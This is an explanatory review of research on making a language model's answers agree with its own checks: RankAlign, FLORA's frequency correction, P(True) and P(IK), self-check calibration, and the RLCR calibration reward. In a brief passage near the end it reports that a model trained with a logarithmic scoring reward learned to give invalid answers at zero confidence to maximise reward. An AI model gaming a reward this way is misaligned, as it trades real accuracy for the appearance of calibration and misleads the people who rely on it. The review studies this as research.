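Consistency fine-tuning tests a model on one answer and a yes-or-no verdict on it. A model can pass this test while its generator and validator disagree about nearly every other answer. On the Volvo B58 question, for example, Gemma-2-9B's generator favoured BMW and its validator accepted BMW, but the validator gave an even higher score to "Volvo Buses", which the generator almost never produced.

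RankAlign, a training method from April 2025, uses a stricter test. It compares the scores of the two roles over a whole set of candidate answers, including unlikely ones. For a question and a candidate answer y, let G(y) be the probability that the generator produces y, and V(y) the probability that the validator replies "Yes" when asked about y. The test converts both to log-odds:

generator score = log[G(y) / (1 − G(y))]

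validator score = log[V(y) / (1 − V(y))]

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 converts to a log-odds score of 0, 0.9 to 2.2 and 0.99 to 4.6. The conversion matters most for the generator, because most of its probabilities are tiny. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 look almost the same, but their log-odds are −6.9 and −11.5.

Consistency is then the Pearson correlation between the two scores. On the scale used here, it is 100 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. RankAlign also measures it separately among right answers and among wrong ones. This is a harder test, because two roles that both score right answers above wrong ones can have a high overall correlation even if they order the answers within each group very differently.

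The yes-or-no test and the correlation often disagree. The developers trained small models with a version of consistency fine-tuning and measured both:

| Model and task | Own answers the validator accepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, word substitution | 41.5% → 93.4% | 58.4 → 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TriviaQA | 80.9% → 99.9% | 19.4 → 20.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, hypernyms | 92.7% → 81.2% | 76.4 → 73.0 |
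| Llama-3.2-3B, hypernyms | 5.0% → 50.0% | 78.5 → 79.0 |

In the word-substitution task, the model gives a word that could replace another in a given sentence. In the hypernym task, it names the category a thing belongs to, as in "corgis are a kind of dog". The acceptance rates don't include Li and colleagues' safeguard against a validator that always answers yes. Gemma's validator may have learned to always answer yes on TriviaQA, where the training data contained only right answers.

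### The ranking loss

RankAlign trains on pairs of candidates. In the main version, the generator's scores set the order and the validator learns to follow it. If the generator scores candidate w above candidate l, training minimises

−log σ[log V(w) − log V(l)],

where σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.69 if the validator rates the two equally, 0.13 if log V(w) is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The developers used only pairs whose generator scores differed by at least 2.5, which is a factor of about 12 in the odds, so that near-ties would not add noise.

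In a variant called RankAlign-V2G (validator to generator), the validator's scores set the order instead, and G replaces V in the formula. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the answers that the validator scores higher.

The direction of training matters a great deal for truthfulness. The main version trains the validator to rate an answer highly when the generator is likely to give it. If the generator favours a popular misconception, the validator is trained to accept it more readily. Only the V2G variant uses the checks to correct the answers, and it was less effective at closing the gap. The developers suggest that the validator's ranking contains too little information to shift the generator, whose probabilities may be better calibrated to begin with.

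### Higher correlation, worse answers

RankAlign raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average, and some of the gain carried over to other tasks and prompts. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the tasks it was trained on. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Task | Correlation | Mean reciprocal rank | Right answer in generator's top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | 76.4 → 94.2 | 19.4 → 22.1 | 83.7% → 83.8% |
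| Word substitution | 58.4 → 76.6 | 17.9 → 0.2 | 77.7% → 51.1% |
| LAMBADA | 6.1 → 60.0 | 79.0 → 52.9 | 99.3% → 94.8% |
| TriviaQA | 19.4 → 56.8 | 52.8 → 9.6 | 88.6% → 44.5% |

*Mean reciprocal rank* measures how close the right answer is to the top of the generator's ranking. It is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position, here multiplied by 100. A generator that always ranked the right answer second would score 50, and one that always ranked it tenth would score 10.

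The training succeeded most clearly on hypernyms, where the correlation between generator and validator scores rose from 54.8 to 87.5 among right answers and from 45.1 to 89.0 among wrong answers. The generator's ranking hardly changed, but the validator became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, as one would expect if it had copied some of the generator's mistakes.

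On TriviaQA, the generator's ranking collapsed, although the loss contains no term for the generator. Both roles use the same weights, so training one can damage the other. The amount of damage is hard to predict. Llama-3.2-3B's correlation on TriviaQA rose even more, from 13.0 to 70.0, but its mean reciprocal rank stayed at about 47.

The developers also tried the safeguard used in DPO, which measures each probability relative to its value before training. With it, Gemma's mean reciprocal rank on TriviaQA was 45.4 instead of 9.6, and the correlation was also higher, at 67.5. But for Llama, it lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 47.6 to 33.2. The developers judged the safeguard's overall effect neutral to negative.

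The Llama validators failed in a different way, by rejecting right answers. Llama-3.2-3B's validator accepted 100% of the right answers to TriviaQA questions before training and 5% after. In the chat version of the model, the share fell from 64.3% to zero, while the correlation rose from 19.3 to 65.4. The loss function probably explains this. It depends only on the difference between two scores, and V cannot exceed 1, so if the validator already accepts both answers, training has to lower one of their scores. Both answers in every TriviaQA pair were right, so this would lower the score of a right answer. The correlation doesn't reflect the fall because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, a high correlation doesn't make a validator calibrated.

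The V2G variant had mixed effects on answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 9.7 to 49.6 on hypernyms but lowered it from 47.3 to 20.2 on TriviaQA. The validator's AUROC on hypernyms did not fall. Ordinary fine-tuning on right answers gave higher mean reciprocal ranks on both tasks, 74.6 on hypernyms and 63.8 on TriviaQA, but left the correlation on TriviaQA at 33.6, compared with 53.9 for V2G.

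### Right answers that people rarely say

In July 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, who include developers of RankAlign, objected to how it measures the gap between generator and validator. Suppose someone asks a model what a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply is called. Both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are correct, so a good validator should give both a score near 1. But a good generator should say "heart attack" much more often, because most people do. RankAlign's measure counts this reasonable difference as a gap, and training on its main loss would close the gap by teaching the validator that "myocardial infarction" is less correct.

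Questions with several right answers make the problem worse. A model asked to name a noble gas could correctly answer with any of seven elements, from helium to oganesson, a synthetic element that few people have heard of. A validator should accept all seven with near certainty, but the generator has to divide its probability among them, so at most one can have a probability above one half. The generator may also be more likely to say "hydrogen", which is wrong but very common, than "oganesson".

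Researchers had already met this problem in multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and this can leave "whirlpool bath" ranked below a wrong option. They proposed *frequency correction*, which divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". Even a rare answer then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual.

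With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. However, accuracy on the easier part of ARC fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.

### Relating the two scores

Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction from a model of an ideal agent. The agent is unsure which answers are right, so it assigns a probability to each of many possible sets of right answers. One set might contain all seven noble gases, and another might leave out oganesson or include hydrogen. V(y) is the total probability of the sets that contain y.

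Asked for a right answer, the agent picks one from whichever set it currently believes, and it never picks an answer outside that set. Let π(y) be the average chance that it picks y, given that it believes y is right. Then

G(y) = V(y) · π(y).

Now ask the agent for a *wrong* answer. It picks only from outside the set. Let π′(y) be the average chance that it picks y, given that it believes y is wrong, and let G′(y) be the overall probability that it gives y in reply to this request. Then

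G′(y) = [1 − V(y)] · π′(y).

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives their Theorem 1, which holds whenever V(y) is strictly between 0 and 1:

V(y) / [1 − V(y)] = [G(y) / G′(y)] · r(y), where r(y) = π′(y) / π(y).

The left side is the validator's odds. The right side compares the generator's probability for an answer with the probability that the agent gives the same answer when asked for a wrong one. A common word has a high probability under both requests, so its frequency largely cancels.

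In an invented example, the agent is 95% sure that helium and oganesson are noble gases and 5% sure that hydrogen is. It is as likely to pick each element under one request as under the other, so π and π′ are the same and r is 1.

| Answer | V | π and π′ | G | G′ | G / G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 19 |
| Oganesson | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.00005 | 19 |
| Hydrogen | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.05 |

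The raw generator is 400 times as likely to generate helium as oganesson, and it ranks hydrogen above oganesson. The ratio G/G′ is 19 to 1 for both helium and oganesson, exactly matching the validator's odds, and it ranks hydrogen last.

Taking logarithms and dropping r gives the frequency-corrected generator score:

s(y) = log G(y) − log G′(y).

Nobody can measure r in a real model, because it depends on averages over beliefs that the model may not have. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore set r to 1. They justify this by assuming that π and π′ both reflect how common an answer is, whether or not the answer is correct.

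The assumption can fail harmlessly. An agent that must choose among countless wrong answers will usually give each one a smaller chance than it would if that answer were one of seven right ones. If this makes r 0.1 for every answer, all corrected scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the correlation within a question stay the same.

The problem arises when r differs from answer to answer. Suppose the agent, when asked for a wrong answer, usually gives an absurd one, such as "banana", and picks hydrogen with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.3. Then G′ for hydrogen is 0.000475, and G/G′ is about 32. Hydrogen now ranks above helium, although the agent still assigns a 95% probability to hydrogen being wrong.

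A real model may well behave like this. Rodriguez and colleagues note that developers do little to train models to give wrong answers on request, so G′ is probably the least reliable part of the score. They therefore also test a version that takes less compute, replacing G′(y) with the probability of the answer text with no question before it. But Holtzman and colleagues found that such unconditional estimates "vary wildly", because GPT-2 and GPT-3 never learned to estimate the probability of a short excerpt out of context. They used a generic prompt instead.

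Two other papers suggest further reasons to be cautious about subtracting the whole frequency term. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that Holtzman and colleagues' correction penalises an answer that is right for many questions. They also found that the correction usually helped when the prompt did not list the options, but usually hurt models that benefited from seeing them. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, study how to compare models' probabilities with people's judgments of sentences. They call it a strong assumption that every model needs the same adjustment for length and word frequency.

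### FLORA's training objective

The method built on the corrected score is called FLORA, for Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question. Let y⁺ be the answer that the validator scores higher and y⁻ the one it scores lower, where the difference exceeds a set margin. Training minimises

−log σ[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)] − λ_G · Σ log G(y) − λ_V · Σ log P(correct verdict on y).

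The first term is the ranking loss, which now runs from validator to generator and uses corrected scores. The second term sums over only the answers labelled correct and makes them more likely. The third trains the validator to reply "Yes" or "No" in line with the labels. λ_G and λ_V set the weights of these last two terms, and pairs without labels use only the ranking loss.

The labels also restrict which pairs the ranking loss uses. FLORA keeps a labelled answer as y⁺ only if it is right, and as y⁻ only if it is wrong, so it drops a pair if both answers are labelled and the validator scores the wrong one above the right one. This keeps the generator from learning the validator's known mistakes, but it also means that on fully labelled pairs the ranking loss always pushes the right answer above the wrong one, as it would if a person had ordered them.

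### What the correction does before training

Rodriguez and colleagues tested three tasks:

- *IFEval*: follow instructions with checkable constraints, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-4o mini wrote the right and wrong responses. There were 79 training prompts and 20 test prompts.
- *HumanEval*: complete a Python function. A solution is right if it passes all the unit tests. The researchers tested on 82 of the 164 problems, with solutions from a range of other models.
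- *Category membership*: complete a sentence such as "An example of a fruit is a …". The ten test categories did not appear in training.

In each case, the tested model scored a fixed set of prewritten answers. The researchers then measured how well the generator's scores separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) and how strongly those scores correlated with the validator's log-odds.

The correction made a large difference before any training. These results are for Gemma-2-9b-it, except on HumanEval, which used the larger Gemma-4-31b-it. Each cell gives AUROC and then correlation, both multiplied by 100.

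| Generator score | IFEval | HumanEval | Category membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57.5 / 16.3 | 65.7 / 34.1 | 66.9 / 31.5 |
| Minus unconditional probability | 81.0 / 44.0 | 72.9 / 22.4 | 77.7 / 50.0 |
| Minus wrong-answer probability | 64.5 / 25.3 | 71.1 / 38.5 | 81.2 / 48.0 |

On HumanEval, subtracting the unconditional probability raised AUROC but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4. This is the table's only exception to the claim in the paper's text that both corrections improve both measures on every task.

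One IFEval prompt shows why the raw score does so badly. The model must rewrite "The boots are warm but a little uncomfortable" as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Short, generic emails with few placeholders get high generator scores, partly because they stay close to the prompt and partly because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. The raw score had an AUROC of 43.1, worse than chance, and a correlation of −0.24. Correction raised these to 85.3 and 0.64, and training then raised them only a little further, to 90.8 and 0.75.

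Across all IFEval prompts, AUROC rose from 57.5 with raw scores to 85.1 with corrected scores after training. The correction alone produced 75% to 85% of that rise. This is a range because the paper reports 81.0 for the corrected but untrained model in one table and 78.2 in another. The correction accounted for a little over half of the rise on category membership and a quarter on HumanEval. A similar contrast between prompts also produced most of the Consensus Game's gain on ARC-Challenge.

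So a good part of the measured gap on these tasks came from the raw generator score, not from real disagreement. The generator and validator had compatible information about which answers were right, but the raw score also reflected length and wording. Correcting the score reveals the shared information about correctness but doesn't improve the answers.

### Results after training

The next table compares FLORA with other methods. *Supervised* means ordinary fine-tuning with only the two labelled terms of FLORA's loss. RankAlign here uses the ranking loss without the correction, the labelled terms or the rule that both answers belong to the same question. The two FLORA columns show versions that subtract different quantities during training. Every method, including the untrained model, uses a corrected score at test time. Cells again give AUROC and correlation.

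| Task and model | Untrained | Supervised | Consistency fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA, unconditional | FLORA, wrong-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9b-it | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 58.7 / 0.8 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 | 60.8 / 34.4 |
| IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 69.8 / 22.4 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 | 66.0 / 44.7 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b-it | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 74.9 / 49.0 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 92.2 / 66.8 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
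| HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 92.6 / 53.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 83.2 / 58.9 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9b-it | 81.2 / 48.0 | 88.1 / 64.0 | 85.3 / 50.8 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 | 92.3 / 72.2 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 / 42.9 | 82.6 / 48.6 | 80.1 / 56.6 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 87.3 / 69.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

The better FLORA version has the highest AUROC in four of the six rows and ties with RankAlign in another. Its advantage is largest on the two tasks with long answers. On category membership, where the answers are a word or two, RankAlign does about as well without any correction during training.

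But no single version is always better. On IFEval with Gemma, subtracting the wrong-answer probability during training reduced AUROC from 78.2 to 60.8. A developer would need labelled answers to find out which version works better. The IFEval results come from only 20 test prompts, though the gain in correlation, from 35.5 to 62.8, is large compared with the standard error of about 4.

Coding is the hardest task to interpret. Rodriguez and colleagues put the variable names in all the correct solutions in capital letters to create answers that were right but unlikely. A model trained on labelled solutions could therefore learn that capitals mark a right answer, and this cue would work equally well on the test problems. That might be why supervised fine-tuning alone raised Qwen's AUROC from 65.7 to 94.1, higher than either version of FLORA. The correction had also lowered the untrained Gemma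 model's correlation from 34.1 to 22.4, so the rise to 76.3 looks bigger than it would from the raw score.

To isolate the effect of the correction during training, the researchers removed it and kept everything else, including the correction at test time:

| Task | AUROC with correction in training | AUROC without | Correlation with correction in training | Correlation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
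| IFEval | 85.1 | 78.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| HumanEval | 94.2 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 60.2 |
| Category membership | 92.5 | 90.9 | 73.8 | 73.1 |

On IFEval, training without the correction raised the correlation between generator and validator scores from 35.5 to 61.1, but AUROC stayed at about 78, so the generator got no better at separating right responses from wrong ones.

### The rerun of consistency fine-tuning

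Consistency fine-tuning did worst on IFEval with Gemma, where it cut the correlation from 35.5 to 0.8. The drop came from the generator's ranking, whose AUROC fell from 78.2 to 58.7, while the validator's AUROC hardly changed (78.4 to 77.7).

This experiment differed from the original method in that the answers came from the dataset instead of the model. The filter kept an answer if its generator and validator scores were both above average or both below. A right answer with rare wording has a low generator score and a high validator score, so this filter tends to discard it. On IFEval it would discard many long, careful responses for the same reason. This may explain the collapse, although the same filter did not cause a collapse in Qwen.

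In the other five settings, consistency fine-tuning raised both the correlation and AUROC. The correlation gains ranged from 0.9 points for Qwen on IFEval to 26.6 for Gemma on HumanEval. So the method can fail badly on long answers, but the rerun doesn't show that it usually does.

### Validator quality and the role of labels

A model can satisfy a ranking loss in undesirable ways, as happened with RankAlign's Llama validators. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a related problem in DPO called *likelihood displacement*, in which training on preferences makes the preferred reply less likely. The probability can move to replies with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

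Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked whether FLORA had made the validator worse. The validator's accuracy at yes-or-no verdicts rose on IFEval and HumanEval. The largest gain was for Gemma-4 on HumanEval, from 71.4% to 88.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on category membership, for Gemma-4 from 87.1% to about 85%, which is within the margin of error. FLORA trains the validator on labels directly, so a large drop would have been surprising.

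The labels probably account for some of the generator's improvement too. On IFEval, the untrained Gemma generator, once its score was corrected, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the validator did, with an AUROC of 78.2 against 78.4. After training, the generator reached 85.1 and the validator 79.4. A simpler explanation than self-agreement is that the labels removed the validator's mistakes from the training pairs, although a generator trained on a noisy validator can sometimes outperform it by averaging out its errors. The researchers also used labels to choose their settings, and left out any model whose validator had an AUROC below 65%. FLORA's results are therefore not evidence that a model can improve this much by agreeing with itself on questions whose answers nobody knows.

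The researchers also did not show that FLORA improves the answers a model gives. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether a model ranks unlikely answers correctly. Correct ranking is useful when a model has to score answers from elsewhere or choose among several of its own. But a model writes its replies using raw probabilities, not corrected ones. An answer's corrected score can rise because the subtracted term falls, while the chance of the model giving that answer stays the same. After training, a model could rank the email with ten placeholders above the short one and still write the short one.

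## Whether a model's check of its own answer is a calibrated confidence

RankAlign and FLORA train a model to rank answers similarly when it generates them and when it checks them. A good ranking is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. If a validator gives Canberra a 99% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 98%, it ranks them correctly, but the score for Sydney doesn't warn the user that the answer is wrong.

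Several studies have tested how well the validator's probability of "Yes" or "True" estimates the chance that the answer is right.

### P(True): confidence in a given answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, then showed the model the question, its answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability the model assigned to (A) *P(True)*. Their models, built at Anthropic, had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and most had been trained only to predict text. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school word problems, Python programming and LAMBADA.

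The largest model was well calibrated when it judged answer options taken from existing multiple-choice tests, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. It had more trouble judging its own answers. With a fixed prompt, P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated. In arithmetic, for example, the model gave almost every answer a P(True) above 50%.

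Calibration became reasonably good when the prompt contained 20 judged examples from the same task, but the extra examples improved AUROC much less. So the model could already rank its answers, and the examples mainly helped it scale its confidence correctly. That scaling depended on the correct verdicts supplied with the examples.

Two other results are relevant to consistency training. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones, so a model's checks are probably least reliable on answers at its own level. When Kadavath and colleagues showed a model five of its samples before asking about one of them, its judgments of short answers improved significantly, but its judgments of programs and worked solutions improved less.

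### P(IK): a forecast before answering

*P(IK)*, short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate, before it proposes an answer, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If, for example, 20 were right, they put the question into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict the label.

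On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were very well calibrated. The table shows the results on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on every task listed except GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
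| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The ranking carried over to some extent, and very well on arithmetic, but calibration often did not. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low forecast, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, the forecasts went from mostly too low to too high as the training data became more varied.

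P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's predicted chance of answering correctly was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the model had never trained on questions with articles attached.

It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size, trained on different data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the second got right. The second model's average was 7 points higher on the questions only it got right. Both models therefore showed some self-knowledge, but not much.

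These are results from 2022 on models that are now far behind.

### Self-checks compared with plain likelihoods

A check requires an extra pass through the model, while the model's probabilities for its answers are available without one. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether the check is worth the extra pass, using five small open models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and a version of TruthfulQA with fixed options.

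For each question, Phalod computed the log-probability of every option, divided it by the option's length in tokens, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. This gave three measures of confidence:

1. *Average likelihood*: the chosen option's share of the probability when the scores are averaged over length.
2. *Total likelihood*: the same share without the division by length. It can select a different option, so Phalod scored it on its own selections.
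3. *Self-check*: the probability of "True" when a second prompt asks the model whether its answer is correct.

The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
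| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The self-check was clearly the best ranking for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge, but it was not the best for any model on TruthfulQA. Qwen-7B's AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA, where total likelihood, which needs no second prompt, reached 0.742.

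TinyLlama's self-check ranked answers worse than chance on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC of 0.363 means that a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one about 64% of the time. Reversing the scores would have ranked answers better than either likelihood did, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled answers.

A developer might let Qwen-7B decline questions so that it gets at most 10% of the ones it answers wrong. Under that limit, it can answer 46% of ARC-Challenge questions using the self-check, compared with 33% using total likelihood and 1% using average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it can answer 0.3% using the self-check and 12% using total likelihood.

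The wording of the check also affected the results. When Phalod introduced the check as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, from below the AUROC of average likelihood to slightly above it. On ARC-Challenge, the change of wording made almost no difference for the models that did well.

The DeepSeek result is probably an unfair test of that model. It learned to write out long reasoning before answering, but Phalod read each verdict from the next token, so the model could not reason first. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 28%, close to guessing.

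Phalod also reports expected calibration error, and the picture changes:

| Model | ARC: average → self-check | TruthfulQA: average → self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.134 → 0.064 | 0.109 → 0.073 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.119 → 0.272 | 0.075 → 0.307 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.166 → 0.239 | 0.123 → 0.351 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.080 → 0.538 | 0.040 → 0.591 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.383 → 0.339 | 0.399 → 0.340 |

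In six of the ten cases, replacing likelihood with a self-check improved either ranking or calibration but worsened the other. Qwen-7B's self-check on ARC-Challenge had by far the best ranking in the study, but a higher calibration error than likelihood. DeepSeek's self-checks ranked answers worse than average likelihood did but were slightly better calibrated. A developer could therefore use Qwen-7B's check to decide which answers to withhold, but should not present a score of 90% to users as a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

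### Why popular misconceptions are the hard case

Many wrong answers to ARC-Challenge's science questions are slips, in which the model picks the wrong option after a faulty inference. Nothing in particular makes it favour that option again when the question is asked in a different form, so the check is a partly independent second attempt.

A model's check of its own answer is unlikely to catch the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model trained on many repetitions of this claim is likely to produce it when asked about knuckle cracking, and also likely to label it true when asked to check it, because both responses draw on the same sentences in the training data. The check adds no new evidence, and it may even raise the model's confidence, since a familiar sentence looks more plausible when written out in full.

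Phalod offers a similar explanation, but only as an interpretation. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, including the length and style of their options, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the type of error.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, when it chose from a full list of lettered options. Phalod's check instead showed the model one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. A model may be less confident in a misconception when the correct answer is listed beside it, but in ordinary use someone would first have to supply that answer.

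### Perfect correlation, wrong confidence

Phalod's results show that good ranking and good calibration don't always occur together in practice. A short calculation shows that even perfect agreement between generator and validator, as RankAlign measures it, would not ensure that they do.

In a hypothetical example, answers fall into five groups of equal size. The generator's scores equal the correct log-odds that an answer is right, and the validator's log-odds are three times as large.

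| Chance of being right | Generator's log-odds | Validator's log-odds | Validator's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.22 | 77% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.54 | 93% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4.16 | 98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6.59 | 99.9% |

The two columns of log-odds form a straight line when plotted against each other, so their correlation is 100, the maximum. The validator has the same AUROC as a perfectly calibrated score, because both rank the answers in the same order. But it gives 93% confidence to answers that have a 70% chance of being right, and its expected calibration error over the five groups is 0.14.

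More generally, let the validator's log-odds be

a × (correct log-odds) + b.

The correlation with the correct log-odds is 100 for every positive a and every b, but the validator is calibrated only if a is 1 and b is 0. If a is 1 and b is −3, it would give 31% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. RankAlign's training probably caused this kind of downward shift in Llama.

A stricter measure of agreement would not detect this miscalibration either. If the generator's scores were also three times too large, the generator and validator would match exactly on every answer, and both would still assign 93% to an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

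Real models do make errors of scale. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, and these models looked badly overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three different tests. For a choice between two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a confidence of 95% becomes 76%.

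When the error is this simple, a developer can correct it by estimating one or two numbers, normally from a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

### What a calibration objective needs

Pres and colleagues make the same requirement explicit in their framework. For calibration, the model reads a question and states a probability q that it will answer correctly. It then answers N times, and aᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The consistency function is

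φ = score(q, (a₁ + … + a_N)/N),

where "score" is a proper scoring rule. A model that states 70% and then gets 7 of 10 samples right does as well as it can. This is close to what Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) to do.

Under this formula, calibration is a form of consistency between what a model reports about itself and how it performs. But Pres and colleagues note that the model cannot compute aᵢ by itself. This function needs an outside source of truth, whereas agreement between generator and validator can be measured without one.

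The validator can't replace the answer key. If aᵢ were 1 whenever the validator accepted answer i, the model could compute everything itself, but training would then reward a stated confidence that matches the validator's acceptance rate rather than the answers' accuracy. A model that answers Sydney ten times when asked for Australia's capital, and accepts it each time, would learn to state 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

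*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), however, describes a method that reduces calibration error without labels. It improved on the calibration of instruction-tuned models in all nine combinations of model and dataset in the paper. Some of the missing information may be in the base model. On one test, the base version of Qwen3-8B had 77% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03, while the instruction-tuned version had 83% accuracy and an error of 0.13. Base models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so their probabilities reflect a good deal of outside evidence, and later training can distort those probabilities. Comparing a model with its base version is still different from comparing its answers with its checks.

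### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained calibration directly against known answers. Their method, *Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards* (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared difference between confidence and correctness, as in the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at zero confidence scores 0.

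One might worry that a model could do well by giving answers it expects to be wrong and saying so. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and at that point it works out to

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true chance.

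Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score instead of the squared one, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The wrong answer earns more unless the best available answer has at least about a 65% chance of being right. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse and performed only slightly worse than RLCR.

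Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.37, and RLCR lowered it to 0.03 with nearly the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Damani and colleagues then tested the same models on six datasets that were not in the training data:

| Dataset | Accuracy after ordinary training | Calibration error | Accuracy after RLCR | Calibration error |
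|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 0.88 | 12.1% | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.38 | 60.8% | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.09 | 91.3% | 0.30 |
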